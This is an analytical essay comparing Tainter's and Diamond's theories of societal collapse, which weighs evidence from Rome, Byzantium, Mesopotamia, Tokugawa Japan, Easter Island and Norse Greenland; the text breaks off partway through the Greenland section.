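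Roman (2023), in *Theories and Models*, goes further and calls it almost paradoxical that societies should collapse under conditions they have dealt with since they began. But a society that has survived many mild droughts may still not survive a severe one. Tainter allows for this possibility, and says that to establish it, researchers would need to know the climate, the population, the crop yields, how much the people and their government needed, and how far they could adapt. When he wrote, nobody had collected such data systematically.

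Other theories blame the society's inability to adapt. Tainter finds three pictures of society behind them and rejects each one:

- **The Dinosaur** is a huge society that has adapted so well to past conditions that it can no longer change. The anthropologist Elman Service argued that success makes a society conservative, so that less specialised neighbours overtake it.
- **The Runaway Train** can continue only in the direction it is already going. Guglielmo Ferrero argued that Roman governments spent more on the cities and taxed farming harder, which made the countryside emptier and the cities' problems worse.
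- **The House of Cards** is fragile by nature. Kent Flannery and Roy Rappaport argued that the specialised parts of a complex society depend on one another so closely that trouble in one place spreads everywhere.

Tainter argues that complex societies have often changed direction or recovered from crises. Geoffrey Conrad and Arthur Demarest described the Aztecs and the Inca as trapped in endless conquest. The Aztecs needed captives to sacrifice, and each new Inca emperor needed fresh land because the courts of dead emperors kept theirs. Tainter points out that the late rulers Moctezuma II and Huascar apparently saw that conquest was no longer worthwhile and tried to reform these customs. The Spanish arrived before anyone could tell whether the reforms would succeed. He says that when a society really cannot change, its inability to do so has to be explained and can't be treated as an explanation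 in itself.

Tainter's own theory is closer to these models than he admits. A society that has to keep adding complexity resembles a runaway train, and one that has spent its reserves a house of cards. Unlike the models, though, Tainter explains how the society got into that condition. He criticises Phillips, who argued in 1979 that mature states leave themselves no spare resources, for forgetting that rulers can raise taxes or farm more intensively. Someone could make the same criticism of Tainter. He could reply that these measures also bring falling returns, but he would have to show this for each society.

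### The dispute with Diamond

Diamond presents chapter 14 of *Collapse*, with its four stages, as his answer to Tainter's remark about societies sitting by and watching. He unfairly says Tainter dismissed resource depletion "out of hand". Tainter examined the theory at some length, accepted that no society can stay complex once it has depleted its resources beyond a certain point, and asked for better evidence.

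In a Tanner lecture, Diamond says that most traditional societies knew far more about their natural surroundings than most modern people do, and that their precautions sometimes worked. He and Tainter agree that people can notice trouble and plan for it. They disagree about how often this fails, and neither has a count of the failures.

In his 2005 review, Tainter praises Diamond's case studies but not his ideas. He thinks Diamond began by assuming that environmental damage causes collapses and never quite gave up the assumption, even after he added climate, neighbours, trade and society's responses to his list of causes. Tainter complains that Diamond falls back on courage, luck and the character of leaders when the environment does not explain enough. He believes Diamond would have understood decisions better by asking what resources a society puts into complexity and what it gets in return.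 Diamond says little about Tainter's theory in *Collapse*. *Meditations on Collapse*, a review for Resilience, notes that Diamond refers to Tainter's book only three times, and briefly.

In *Archaeology of Overshoot and Collapse* (2006), Tainter objects that some of Diamond's examples are not collapses. On Pitcairn and Henderson, the settlers left or died once the voyages from Mangareva stopped. Tainter writes that if the International Space Station lost its supply flights, future historians would not wonder what had happened to the astronauts. His objection is fair under his definition of collapse but not under Diamond's broader one.

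In the same article, Tainter concedes that in two Mesopotamian collapses, information about failing agriculture "either failed to reach the government or was ignored", and that the government responded to poor harvests by demanding more. These are failures to perceive and to act, much like those Diamond describes. Tainter says he cannot yet explain why rulers would undermine the farming they depended on.

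Diamond has also moved towards Tainter. He attributes the decline of the Khmer Empire at Angkor, in Cambodia, partly to its irreversible commitment to an enormous system of reservoirs and canals. The system was hard to maintain, and floods and droughts finally overwhelmed it. Tainter's theory would predict this sequence of a burdensome solution followed by a shock.

The two theories can also be true of the same society. A falling marginal return is a slow trend, and it may be harder to notice than a shrinking forest because nobody adds up the cost and benefit of every office, canal and fort. The administrators Tainter describes could respond sensibly to each crisis and still not notice that their responses were getting more expensive. His 2005 review comes close to this point. In it, he says that environmental damage may come long after the decision that caused it, so the link between benefits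 and costs is often hidden.

### Can anyone measure it?

Tainter says the ideal test would be to quantify the costs and benefits of complexity in many societies and track them over time. He says this is impossible for the ancient societies that collapsed, because none kept detailed enough records, and that such figures are hard to obtain even for modern societies. He therefore relies on three case studies: the Western Roman Empire, the Maya of the southern lowlands and the Chacoans.

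The costs of complexity are easier to measure than the benefits. Historians can sometimes estimate taxes, and archaeologists can estimate the labour in a building, but safe frontiers, full granaries and settled disputes have no common unit. It is also unclear what to compare these benefits with. Suppose a new canal keeps food supplies at 2,000 calories per person per day when they would otherwise have dropped to 1,500. The canal provides 500 calories per person per day, but a historian who sees 2,000 both before and after might conclude that it achieved nothing. An apparent fall in the return on complexity may therefore only mean that the problems have become harder.

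All three of Tainter's main cases collapsed, so they cannot show how many societies had falling returns and survived. Edmund Leach, the anthropologist from whom Tainter took the example of the Kachin, reviewed the book in the London Review of Books. He accepted that Tainter was well informed about sites in New Mexico and Arizona but wrote that he seemed to know very little about those in Asia and the Mediterranean. Even a clear pattern of falling returns might have another cause, since the chemist Ugo Bardi and colleagues have produced a similar curve from a model of resource depletion.

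### Research productivity

Modern societies keep figures on research, so Tainter and others have used it to test whether returns fall. His 1988 book cites an estimate that spending on research and development has to grow by 4 to 5 per cent a year to raise productivity by 2 per cent. The economist F. M. Scherer observed that this could not go on indefinitely, because everyone would eventually have to become a scientist. If researchers made up 1 per cent of a workforce of constant size and their number grew by 4.5 per cent a year, the whole workforce would be researchers in about 105 years.

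In *Complexity and the Productivity of Innovation* (2010), Deborah Strumsky, José Lobo and Tainter found that the number of United States patents per inventor fell by more than a fifth between 1974 and 2005, while teams of inventors grew larger. This fits the theory, since harder problems should need more specialists. But a patent may protect a trivial improvement or a major invention, so fewer patents per inventor does not necessarily mean less benefit per inventor. Gilbert reports that Tainter is still studying how much the people, money and energy needed for innovation have increased over the past few decades.

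Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues provided stronger evidence in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They measured research productivity by dividing the growth rate that research produces by the number of researchers, adjusted for their wages. The number of transistors on a computer chip had doubled about every two years, but keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They found that research productivity was falling in farming and medicine too, and estimated that it halves about every 13 years across the American economy.

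Whether chip research shows diminishing returns depends on what counts as a benefit. Each researcher now contributes a much smaller percentage increase in transistors per chip than in the 1970s, but adds far more transistors, because doubling a chip with a billion transistors adds a billion, while doubling one with 1,000 adds only 1,000. Neither measure shows how much better off people are, which is what matters for Tainter's curve.

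Even on the more pessimistic measure, research still brings gains. That would put it between C1 and C2 on the curve, where benefits grow ever more slowly, rather than beyond C2, where more spending does harm. Research is also just one part of a society's complexity, and was a very small part in the ancient world. Tainter notes that farming societies seldom produced enough surplus to pay for research, so falling returns in modern laboratories cannot explain why any of them collapsed.

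## Written records: what Roman, Mesopotamian and Japanese rulers knew and did

Of Tainter's three main cases, Rome left the fullest written records. Historians know roughly how much its government earned, how many soldiers it paid and how much silver it put in its coins. They can also read laws in which emperors described their troubles. These records let them ask whether rulers overlooked a slow threat or saw it and chose the wrong remedy.

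### Rome runs short of money

For a long time, Rome's conquests paid for themselves. In 167 BC the Romans seized the treasury of the king of Macedonia and stopped taxing themselves. In 130 BC they annexed the kingdom of Pergamon, in what is now western Turkey, and by Tainter's figures the state budget rose from 100 million to 200 million sesterces. Pompey raised it to 340 million after conquering Syria in 63 BC. Julius Caesar took so much gold from Gaul that the metal lost 36 per cent of its value.

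These gains could not last. By the time of Augustus, the first emperor (27 BC to AD 14), Rome held most of the rich lands around the Mediterranean. Its remaining neighbours were either poor, like the Germans, or strong, like the Parthians of Persia, so Augustus ended the policy of expansion. His income was about 500 million sesterces a year, and he paid each legionary 225 denarii (900 sesterces). If a legion had 5,000 men, basic pay for his 25 legions cost about 112 million sesterces, more than a fifth of his income. He also gave free wheat to some 200,000 families in Rome. Augustus often complained that he was short of money, and he introduced an unpopular 5 per cent inheritance tax to pay for soldiers' retirement.

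Later emperors could see the problem too. Revenue had more than doubled by the 70s AD, but costs kept rising. The government rarely borrowed, and it taxed at fixed rates that it could not easily raise in a crisis. Trajan (98–117) tried conquest again, but the booty apparently did not cover the cost of his campaigns. His successor, Hadrian, recognised that the new territory in Mesopotamia and Assyria was too expensive to run and gave it up.

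### Less silver in the coins

An emperor who needed money could add copper to the denarius, the main silver coin, and strike more coins from the same silver. Nero did this in AD 64, when he had to pay for a war with Parthia and rebuild Rome after the Great Fire. Tainter (2006), in *Social complexity and sustainability*, says Nero cut the silver content from 98 to 93 per cent, and treats this as the start of a debasement that left the currency worthless two centuries later.

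The decline was less steady than that. For *The Denarius in the First Century*, Butcher and Ponting drilled into the middle of the coins, because the surface can hold extra silver and make a coin seem purer than it is. They found that Nero cut the silver to about 80 per cent, then raised it to about 90 per cent at the end of his reign. Otho lowered it in 69, Domitian restored it to almost pure silver in 82, and Trajan took it back to 80 per cent in 100. Republican officials had also reversed a debasement, in the 80s BC, according to The Past's *Analysis of Roman coinage sheds light on financial crisis*. Butcher and Ponting conclude that emperors wanted good coins and restored the silver when they could.

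Creeping normality is a poor explanation of the early debasements. Someone at the mint had to decide how much copper to add, and emperors who raised the silver content were evidently comparing their coins with an older standard.

After Marcus Aurelius (161–180), no restoration of the coinage lasted. Septimius Severus needed the army's support to stay in power, so he raised soldiers' pay to 400 denarii. But his coins were only about half silver, so the soldiers got roughly the silver in 200 pure coins, less than the 225 that Augustus had paid. Caracalla then introduced a new coin, the antoninianus, valued at two denarii. According to *A Multi-Analytical Approach on Silver-Copper Coins of the Roman Empire* (2022), it weighed only as much as one and a half denarii and contained about the same percentage of silver as the denarius.

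| Coins | Silver content | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Late Augustus to Claudius | Almost pure | Butcher and Ponting |
| Nero, from 64 | About 80%, later 90% | Butcher and Ponting |
| Trajan, from 100 | About 80% | Butcher and Ponting |
| Marcus Aurelius, 161–180 | 70–78% | Tainter |
| Septimius Severus, 193–211 | 43–56% | Tainter |
| Antoninianus, about 238–250 | About 42% | *A Multi-Analytical Approach* |
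| Antoninianus, last issues of 260–270 | Under 5% | *A Multi-Analytical Approach* |

Tainter's figures come from older measurements and may need correcting, as his figures for Nero did, but the fall is so large that corrections are unlikely to remove it.

Ordinary people may have felt the effects late. Historians have usually thought that prices in Roman Egypt stayed steady until about 274, apart from doubling between 160 and 190. Kelly (2021), in *Third-Century Price Inflation Reassessed*, found that this is broadly right for wheat, but that other goods rose in price throughout the period from 160 to 270. The price of wheat rose far less than the coins' silver content fell. For about a century, emperors could pay their bills with debased coins without making bread much more expensive, so they had little reason to stop.

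### The crisis and the cure

Marcus Aurelius inherited a surplus of 675 million denarii, but a plague that lasted about 15 years and wars with Germanic tribes used it up. He auctioned off imperial valuables, raised new taxes and debased the coins, which shows that he knew he was short of money.

From 235 to 284 the empire nearly fell apart. Germanic and Persian armies invaded, Roman generals fought each other, and Gaul, Britain and Spain broke away between 260 and 274. Tainter counts at least 27 recognised emperors in those fifty years, and at least twice as many usurpers whom their rivals killed. An emperor who expected to last a year or two had good reason to debase the currency to buy the army's loyalty at once, even if he understood the damage it would leave to his successors.

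Diocletian, who came to power in 284, and Constantine, who ruled from 306 to 337, rebuilt the state on a larger scale. They increased the army from just over 300,000 men before the crisis to between 500,000 and 600,000. Diocletian shared power with three other rulers, each with his own court, and split the provinces into smaller ones so that governors would find it harder to rebel. The number of officials may have doubled.

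Some of the reforms dealt with real weaknesses. Diocletian created the first system for adjusting each year's tax to expected spending, and Constantine introduced a gold coin that kept its value for seven centuries. Other reforms, such as Diocletian's price limits, failed. A modius of wheat, about nine litres, cost half a denarius in the second century. Diocletian set a maximum price of 100 denarii in 301, but by 338 a modius cost more than 10,000 in Egypt.

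Tainter argues that the reforms saved the empire for a time but made it less able to survive later shocks. Landowners owed tax on their fields whether or not anybody farmed them, and villages had to pay the tax of members who had left. If a third of the farms in a village were empty, each remaining farm had to pay 50% more. This gave more farmers a reason to leave, which raised the bill for those who stayed. Many of the very wealthy got exemptions or moved to country estates, an example of elite insulation.

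Between a third and half of the farmland in some provinces lay unused under Valens (364–378). Tainter gives good reasons to doubt that worn-out soil or a lack of workers fully explains this. Land in Egypt also went out of use, although the Nile renewed the soil every year, and some owners abandoned estates that still had tenants and slaves. His evidence that taxes were to blame is weaker, because it relies partly on complaints from the time. One writer suggested that more people lived off the treasury than paid into it, which was surely an exaggeration.

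Modern historians may also have been too ready to believe such complaints. In 1982 Chester Starr called the late empire a "horrible example of the victory of the state over the individual". Butcher's *Debasement and decline* compares this kind of history with Lenin's supposed forecast that a worthless currency would destroy liberal society in Europe.

Emperors knew that farmers were leaving. Constantine offered retiring soldiers free vacant land, seed and 25,000 folles (a kind of coin) if they would farm, but only 100 folles if they chose another occupation. In 332 he mentioned a rule that tied tenants to their estates. The clearest evidence comes from Valentinian III, who ruled the West from 423 to 455. He publicly admitted that more taxes on landowners or merchants would be devastating, but he introduced a new sales tax of one twenty-fourth anyway because he could not otherwise pay for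 the army's needs.

Rome's rulers could detect the harmful trend, and they tried to deal with it. It is much less clear whether anything they could have done would have saved the western empire. With a smaller army they could have lowered taxes, but they might also have lost more provinces to invaders.

### Invaders, and the half that survived

Some historians reverse Tainter's argument and say that the West ran out of money because outsiders took its land. In 439, for instance, the Vandals captured Carthage, whose region had supplied grain to the city of Rome. The government also had to cut taxes in areas invaders had devastated. With less revenue it could pay fewer soldiers, so it lost more territory. In 476 its Germanic troops, whom it could not pay, deposed the last western emperor. Tainter accepts that invasions and poverty made each other worse, but denies that invasions alone explain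 the collapse. He notes that miners in the Balkans joined the Visigoths in 378, and that some people in Gaul welcomed the invaders.

The eastern half of the empire survived despite having the same institutions and going through the same reforms, so high taxes and a large bureaucracy cannot have been enough to bring down the West. Tainter replies that the East was richer and easier to defend. By his figures, the West had a third of the East's budget and a northern frontier more than twice as long, which left it less than a sixth as much money per kilometre. Valens also stopped taxes from rising in the East and later cut them, while western taxes stayed very high.

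Tainter's explanation is plausible, but the comparison also supports his opponents. If the West fell because it had a longer frontier and more enemies, invasion was a large part of the cause. The evidence best fits a combination of the two, in which the reforms left the West with little to spare and the invaders then took the lands that paid for its defence.

### Did Byzantium recover by simplifying?

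The eastern empire, which historians usually call Byzantium, faced its own crisis in the seventh century. It had lost a quarter to a third of its people to plague after 541, and the Arabs took Syria, Palestine and Egypt, its richest provinces. According to Tainter, the emperors simplified the state, the opposite of what Diocletian had done. Heraclius halved military pay in 616, and the government halved it again in about 659. It could not afford even the reduced pay, so it gave soldiers land in return for hereditary service. It also merged the civil government of the provinces into the army. Tainter thinks soldiers defending their own farms fought better and cost less. After 840 the empire nearly doubled in size.

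Haldon (2016), in *The Empire That Would Not Die*, calls Byzantium's survival a paradox. Arab armies raided the empire every year and tried to take Constantinople, the capital, in 653–54, 674–78, 716–18 and 782 (Bryn Mawr Classical Review, 2016). Open Letters Monthly's *Book Review* of Haldon's book partly credits the loyalty of the provincial gentry, who led the armies and collected the taxes. If so, Byzantium survived partly because it kept a working tax system, not only because it simplified.

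The recovery was also very slow. Using archaeological surveys and pollen, *Not the End of the World?* finds a major fall in population in central and southwestern Anatolia between about 650 and 900. These regions lay on the frontier with the Arabs, so war may have caused the fall, but the simpler state brought no quick revival for most people there. Cities shrank to fortified hilltops, and few people learned more than basic reading and arithmetic. Tainter's description of the seventh century comes close to his own definition of collapse, although he holds that strong rivals kept Byzantium from collapsing.

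The Byzantine emperors simplified because they had no money left to do anything else, not because they had foreseen the dangers of complexity. Tainter likewise concludes that institutions give up their established ways only when they can no longer sustain them. Byzantium's government adapted late and was fortunate to survive until it did.

### Salt in southern Mesopotamia

Farmers in southern Mesopotamia, now southern Iraq, depended on irrigation. River water carries a little salt, which stays in the soil when the water evaporates in a hot climate and adds to any salt that rises from the groundwater. *Salt and silt in ancient Mesopotamian agriculture* (Jacobsen and Adams, 1958) argued that these slow changes helped to break up past civilisations.

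Their case rests largely on clay tablets that recorded crops and harvests. Altaweel, in *Simulating the Effects of Salinization on Irrigation Agriculture in Southern Mesopotamia*, collects the main figures:

| Place and date | Barley and other grain |
|---|---|
| Lagash, about 2400 BC | 2,537 litres per hectare |
| Lagash, about 2100 BC | 1,460 litres per hectare |
| Larsa, about 1700 BC | 897 litres per hectare |
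| About 2350 BC | 80% barley, 15% emmer, 0.6% wheat |
| About 2050 BC | 97.8% barley, 1.7% emmer, 0.2% wheat |

Barley tolerates salt better than wheat, including the old kind called emmer, so farmers might have switched to it as the soil got saltier. But barley already made up most of the crop in 2350 BC, and the authorities might have wanted more of it for other reasons. The fall in yields is more striking, although Larsa is a different city and may always have had poorer fields.

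At Lagash the harvest fell by about 3.6 litres per hectare a year, if it fell steadily. If harvests also varied from year to year with a standard deviation of 400 litres per hectare, the formula for detecting a slow trend implies that the decline would have taken about 84 years to detect. That is too long for one farmer, but not for an office that kept and compared its tablets. Farmers could also have noticed salt on the surface of a field long before anyone worked out the average yield.

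Powell (1985), in *Salt, Seed, and Yields in Sumerian Agriculture*, challenged the theory that the soil got steadily saltier. According to Altaweel, Powell argued that farmers could control salt, for example by flooding a field with extra water to wash it out, so it may not have been a serious problem. Michal Artzy and Daniel Hillel defended the theory in 1988. The tablets alone have not settled the dispute. They suggest that farmers rested their fields and perhaps washed them, but there is no clear evidence of the drainage canals that would have carried the salty water away. The size of a normal harvest is also unknown, so it is hard to call 1,460 litres a bad one.

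Altaweel built a computer model of fields near the cities of Nippur and Uruk as they were in about 2100–2000 BC. Each simulated farmer normally plants barley one year and rests the field the next. The model adds salt from irrigation and groundwater, removes some through rain and washing, and calculates how much the remaining salt reduces the harvest. If the loss is too great, the farmer rests the field for longer. Altaweel found that resting and washing the soil could keep farming going, but that salt could still have seriously limited it in the end. The results support the part of Powell's case that says farmers had remedies that could work. They do not show that real farmers used them enough, because Altaweel had to assume how well the washing worked.

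Resting a field also means less grain at first. A field that yields 2,500 litres every other year averages 1,250 litres a year. A farmer who plants it every year gets more than that until the harvest drops below 1,250 litres, even if the soil is steadily getting worse. So a ruler who wants grain now may refuse to let fields rest even if he understands the danger. Tainter, drawing on Adams, says that rulers in about 2100–2000 BC extended farming onto poor land and irrigated it heavily to get as much grain as possible.

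The answers for Mesopotamia are less certain than those for Rome. Salt was probably building up harmfully in the soil in some places. People could have detected this, and nobody has shown that they failed to notice it. Resting the fields and washing out the salt would have helped, at least for a time, but only if rulers had first accepted smaller harvests.

### Timber in Tokugawa Japan

Japan, one of the successes in Diamond's lecture on Edge, is the usual example of a government that noticed a slow threat and dealt with it. After more than a century of civil war, the Tokugawa shoguns took power in 1603, and their lords cut down great forests to build castles, temples and towns. A fire in 1657 destroyed much of Edo, now Tokyo, and rebuilding it took still more timber.

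In 1666 the shogun's senior officials issued an edict for the river valleys around Kyoto and Osaka. Soil was washing down and blocking the water, so they forbade people to dig up the roots of trees and grass, and ordered them to plant saplings on bare land by the rivers. The edict is evidence, of a kind missing for Easter Island, that officials had noticed the damage, identified a cause and told people what to do about it.

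Conrad Totman's *The Green Archipelago* (1989), the best-known account in English, describes how lords and villages first limited who could cut which trees and later planted trees as a crop. Villagers had their own reasons to join in, since they needed the woods for fuel and for leaves to fertilise their fields. A shortage of timber and firewood hurt both lords and villagers, which made it easier for them to agree that something was wrong.

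It is harder to say how much policy contributed to the recovery. Japan's population grew little between the 1720s and the 1840s, so demand for wood and farmland may have levelled off. In *Collapse*, Diamond adds that Japan's wet climate and fertile volcanic ash helped trees grow back quickly, and that the country had few sheep or goats to eat the seedlings. The same edict might have achieved far less on Easter Island. Japan also shifted some of the pressure on its own land to Hokkaido by getting fish and other goods from the Ainu people there.

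It is therefore clear that Japan faced a threat and that people noticed it. Acting on it probably helped too, but we can't tell how much, because we don't know what would have happened in the eighteenth century without the edicts.

### What is missing from official records

Official records are usually fullest when a government is working well. Census registration in Egypt stopped after AD 250, and fewer people across the empire learned to read and count. Historians therefore know least about the decades in which the Roman state came closest to failing. The emperors of the time probably knew less too, because they depended on the clerks who kept these records.

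A law shows what a ruler wanted, but it doesn't show whether people obeyed. Between 319 and 398, Roman emperors issued at least 22 laws about soldiers' sons who tried to avoid military service. If the early ones had worked, there would have been little need for the rest. Similarly, Japanese edicts ordering people to plant saplings do not prove that anybody planted them.

Most farmers left no account of what they thought. Tainter quotes Zosimus, a writer of the later fifth century, who claimed that people in Thessaly and Macedonia were calling on the barbarians to help them against the tax collectors. Zosimus may have been right, but he was not one of those taxpayers. Mesopotamian clerks recorded how much grain a field produced, but their tablets had no place for a farmer to report that he had watched the salt spread for thirty years.

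Records can show what a ruler decided without showing why. Older historians thought Nero debased the denarius because he was extravagant. Butcher and Ponting suggest that he and later emperors were trying to keep it as pure as they could afford. Both explanations rely largely on the same coins, and no document survives in which Nero gives his reasons.

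## Excavation, ancient DNA and climate records: Easter Island, Norse Greenland and the Maya

The Easter Islanders, the Norse of Greenland and the Maya left no readable account of the decisions for which Diamond blames them, so researchers work from bones, charcoal, mud and cave deposits. This evidence has changed the history of Easter Island most, because the best-known event in that story now appears never to have happened.

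### The missing crash on Easter Island

According to the usual account, which researchers call the ecocide theory, Easter Island's population grew to about 15,000 while people cleared the forest and killed off much of the wildlife. Food then ran short, and in the 1600s famine, war and, in some versions, cannibalism killed most of the islanders and ended statue carving. Europeans first arrived in 1722, and visitors in that century guessed that between 1,500 and 3,000 people lived there. If there had once been 15,000, only 10 to 20 per cent had survived.

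Visitors to Easter Island recorded only a small population. That population crashed later, for reasons unrelated to deforestation. In the 1860s, Peruvian slave raiders kidnapped a third of the islanders, and smallpox then reduced the population to about 110.

Moreno-Mayar and colleagues looked for signs of the supposed crash of the 1600s in the DNA of 15 islanders. Collectors had taken their remains to France by 1935, most of them in 1877. These people had probably lived after the supposed crash but before the slave raids, so it should have left traces in their genomes.

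The method relies on the way chromosomes break and rejoin in each generation. In a small population, people descend from the same few ancestors, and variants on the same chromosome tend to occur together. Breaks separate distant variants faster than close ones, so links between distant variants reflect more recent generations. The team used these patterns to estimate the island's effective population size over the past 100 generations. Effective population size is the size of an idealised population with the same genetic patterns, and it is usually smaller than the actual number of people.

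The estimate reaches its lowest point about 28 generations before these people were born and then rises steadily. At 29 years per generation, the low point falls near AD 1000, more than two centuries before anyone settled the island, so the curve's dates are only rough. A crash in the 1600s would have come three to seven generations before the births, where the curve has no dip.

Different histories can produce similar curves, so the team also simulated populations that shrank once at settlement and again in the 1600s, and ran the same analysis on them. Simulations in which only 10 to 50 per cent of people survived the second loss did not match the real genomes. The best match had no second loss and grew by less than 0.3 per cent a year. A separate, less sensitive test used stretches of DNA that a person inherits in identical form from both parents. It ruled out only crashes that left 20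 per cent or fewer alive. The ecocide theory fails both tests, but they could have missed a disaster as serious as a famine that killed a quarter of the islanders.

The slow growth also casts doubt on the figure of 15,000. At 0.3 per cent a year, a population multiplies by about 2.9 in 350 years, so reaching 15,000 people in 1600 would have required more than 5,000 settlers in 1250. This assumes that the headcount grew at the same rate as the effective population size, but that assumption would have to be badly wrong for the figure to be right.

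### Charcoal and gardens

Archaeologists can also estimate population from radiocarbon dates, assuming that more people light more fires and leave more charcoal. Lima and colleagues added up the probable ages of many samples and found two collapses before Europeans came, in 1430–1550 and 1640–1700, which they linked to lost palms and a drier climate. DiNapoli, Crema and colleagues (2021), in *Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience*, argue that the dating method probably produced these ups and downs. The amount of radioactive carbon in the air has varied, so laboratories use a calibration curve to convert each measurement into calendar years. Where the curve is steep, as it is just before 1500, the conversion can crowd dates together and create a false peak.

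DiNapoli and colleagues set up four models of population growth. One was simple, and in the others palm cover, climate or both could raise or lower the population. They simulated populations from each model, converted them into artificial radiocarbon dates with realistic errors, and kept the 1,000 runs that most closely matched 201 real dates from 47 deposits. In all four models, the population grows until 1722. The team had too few dates to tell which model was best, so it could not rule out effects from drought and forest loss, but it found no evidence of a collapse in the dates.

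The amount of food the islanders could grow should set an upper limit on their population. They grew sweet potatoes among stones, which shelter the plants from wind, keep moisture in the soil and, when freshly broken, release minerals. *Island-wide characterization of agricultural production challenges the demographic collapse hypothesis* (Davis, DiNapoli and colleagues, 2024) trained a computer program on gardens that archaeologists had found on foot, then used it to search infrared satellite images of the whole island. The paper mapped 0.76 square kilometres of rock gardens, where an earlier survey had estimated between 4.9 and 21.1. It calculated that the gardens could feed about 2,000 people on average and 3,901 at most. Adding half as much again for fish and other crops raised the average to about 3,000, which matches the population Europeans reported, so no earlier crash is needed to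 explain that figure.

The calculation uses 760 hectares of gardens, but the mapped area of 0.76 square kilometres is only 76 hectares. With 76 hectares, the same method gives a maximum of about 390 people and an average of about 200. Either the gardens cover ten times the stated area, or the islanders got most of their food elsewhere, in which case the area of the gardens is a poor guide to how many people the island could support. In Smithsonian Magazine's *Easter Island did not collapse from overuse of resources after all*, Christopher Stevenson, an archaeologist who has worked on the island, says the survey significantly underestimates the gardens. Modern building and farming have also disturbed about 25 square kilometres of the island. Davis and colleagues give good reason to distrust the earlier survey, which mistook some roads and lava flows for gardens, but their own maximum of a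 few thousand people is unreliable.

The archaeologists Terry Hunt and Carl Lipo co-wrote both the radiocarbon study and the garden study, and Lipo has long argued that the collapse did not happen. The genetic result is stronger evidence than either study because a different team reached it using a different kind of data. Mathematical models built to explain the crash have lost their best-known example.

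### The forest, the rats and the rain

People and their animals still destroyed the forest, though the pace varied from place to place. *Prolonged drought on Rapa Nui during the decline of megalithic monument construction*, by Stein, Curtin and colleagues, cites pollen studies that date the loss of palms to about 1520–1620 around the wetland of Rano Aroi and about 1350–1800 around the crater lake of Rano Kao. Near Rano Aroi, a woman who grew up beside the forest could have had great-grandchildren who never saw it. Around Rano Kao, the change took some fifteen generations, which fits Diamond's idea of creeping normality better.

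Polynesian settlers also brought rats, perhaps as food. In *Reassessing the Role of Polynesian Rats*, Hunt and Lipo (2025) calculate that the rats could have multiplied to 11.2 million within 47 years, or nearly 700 per hectare, and could have stopped the palms from regenerating by eating 95 per cent of the seeds. These are model results, and critics such as Mieth and Bork think rats did little damage compared with people. But the palms were slow to replace themselves, since they took about 70 years to bear fruit and could live for up to 500, according to Binghamton University's *Rats played major role in Easter Island’s deforestation, study reveals*.

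If the rats did this, the islanders would have had trouble seeing it, because old palms would have stood for centuries after the last seedling and the forest would have looked healthy. Elsewhere in the Pacific, farmers clear a plot, plant it until the soil is poor, and move on while the trees grow back. Settlers who expected the same on Easter Island would have reasoned by false analogy, the kind of mistake Diamond describes in Iceland. But anyone walking through the forest could have seen gnawed nuts and no young palms.

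If rats ate nearly all the palm nuts, there would have been few saplings, and the last palms would have been old, tall and easy to notice. That would also contradict Diamond's account, in which islanders cleared the last palms as unremarkable saplings.

The loss of the seabirds that had fertilised the forest is an even better example of a hidden cause. Early islanders could see they were running out of birds to eat, but they could hardly have known that the trees needed the birds too. Kirch found that settlers on Mangareva also wiped out large seabird populations. He accepted that Easter Island society collapsed, but denied that its people were "eco-vandals".

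Researchers also disagree about how much losing the palms mattered to the islanders. Lipo says they did not need the trees, because their crops grew on cleared land and palms, which are related to grasses, give no timber for canoes or houses. Moreno-Mayar and colleagues say the islanders ran out of wood for canoes and had to give up long voyages. Both could be right if the canoes were made from other kinds of tree. An island without seabirds or ocean-going canoes had lost something valuable, even if its population was still growing.

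Easter Island's climate was also changing. Stein and colleagues infer that rainfall dropped by 600 to 800 mm a year around 1550 and stayed low until at least the early 1700s. The island gets about 1,100 mm a year today, and a shortfall of about 370 mm between 2010 and 2017 was enough to dry out one of its lakes. The evidence comes from leaf wax, which can survive in mud for centuries. Plants store hydrogen from rainwater in this wax, and rain from big storms on the island contains less of the heavy form of hydrogen, so Stein and colleagues could use the wax to estimate past rainfall. At both Rano Aroi and Rano Kao, the hydrogen in the wax changes sharply around 1550.

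The timing is more certain than the amount. In modern measurements, yearly rainfall accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the hydrogen. But the results from the two sites match, and mud stopped settling in the lake at Rano Raraku at about the same time.

From about 1550 the islanders built fewer of the stone platforms on which their statues stood. Chiefs had held power by descent from the first settlers, but now men won it through a ritual athletic contest. The religious centre moved from Rano Raraku, which had dried up, to Rano Kao, which still had water. The islanders also carved basins to catch rain and built cisterns on the coast, where fresh groundwater seeps out. They clearly knew about water shortages, and may have moved to Rano Kao because Rano Raraku had dried up, though the move could also have had religious or political causes. Platform building declined over more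 than a century, which is too slow to count as a collapse under Tainter's definition.

Even an islander who understood what was happening to the forest might have had no island-wide leader to warn. Early ethnographers described many small clans, each with its own land, leaders and ceremonial centre. *Megalithic statue (moai) production on Rapa Nui (Easter Island, Chile)* cites excavations that support this description, although the island's more than 1,000 statues might suggest a powerful king. A clan that spared its own palms could not stop its neighbours from felling theirs or keep out the rats.

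The people of Tikopia did decide together, and they lived there for some three thousand years without losing their trees or their society. Kirch also credits them with limiting their population, sometimes by harsh means. Researchers know far more about what Tikopians thought than about what the Easter Islanders of 1550 thought, because the anthropologist Raymond Firth lived on Tikopia in the 1920s and could ask people directly.

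### Norse Greenland: adapting in order to stay farmers

Norse settlers began farming in southwest Greenland in about 985, and their settlements ended in the mid-fifteenth century. Their population peaked at perhaps 1,400 to 2,200 around 1300. Diamond and others partly blame their disappearance on damage to the land, but *Disequilibrium, Adaptation, and the Norse Settlement of Greenland* (Jackson, Arneborg and colleagues, 2018) finds that erosion was patchy and did little harm to the hayfields. It argues that the Norse got into trouble because they adapted to a changing climate only in ways that let them keep farming.

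The Greenland Norse adapted by changing their diet and their livestock. Food from the sea leaves a different mix of isotopes in human bone from food grown on land. Norse skeletons suggest that the share of the diet from the sea rose from about 40 per cent in the eleventh century to about 80 per cent in the last phase of settlement. Pigs disappeared from small and medium-sized farms, and many poor farmers switched mainly to goats, which cope better with hard winters. Rich farmers had enough stored hay to keep their cattle, which were a mark of rank.

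Several of these changes had drawbacks that would have been hard to foresee:

| What the Norse did | How it helped | The drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Hunted more migrating seals | Replaced food lost to poor hay harvests | Sea ice made the hunt more dangerous and less predictable |
| Manured their hayfields | Raised yields in mild weather | In colder weather, richer soil held more water, which froze and delayed the spring thaw |
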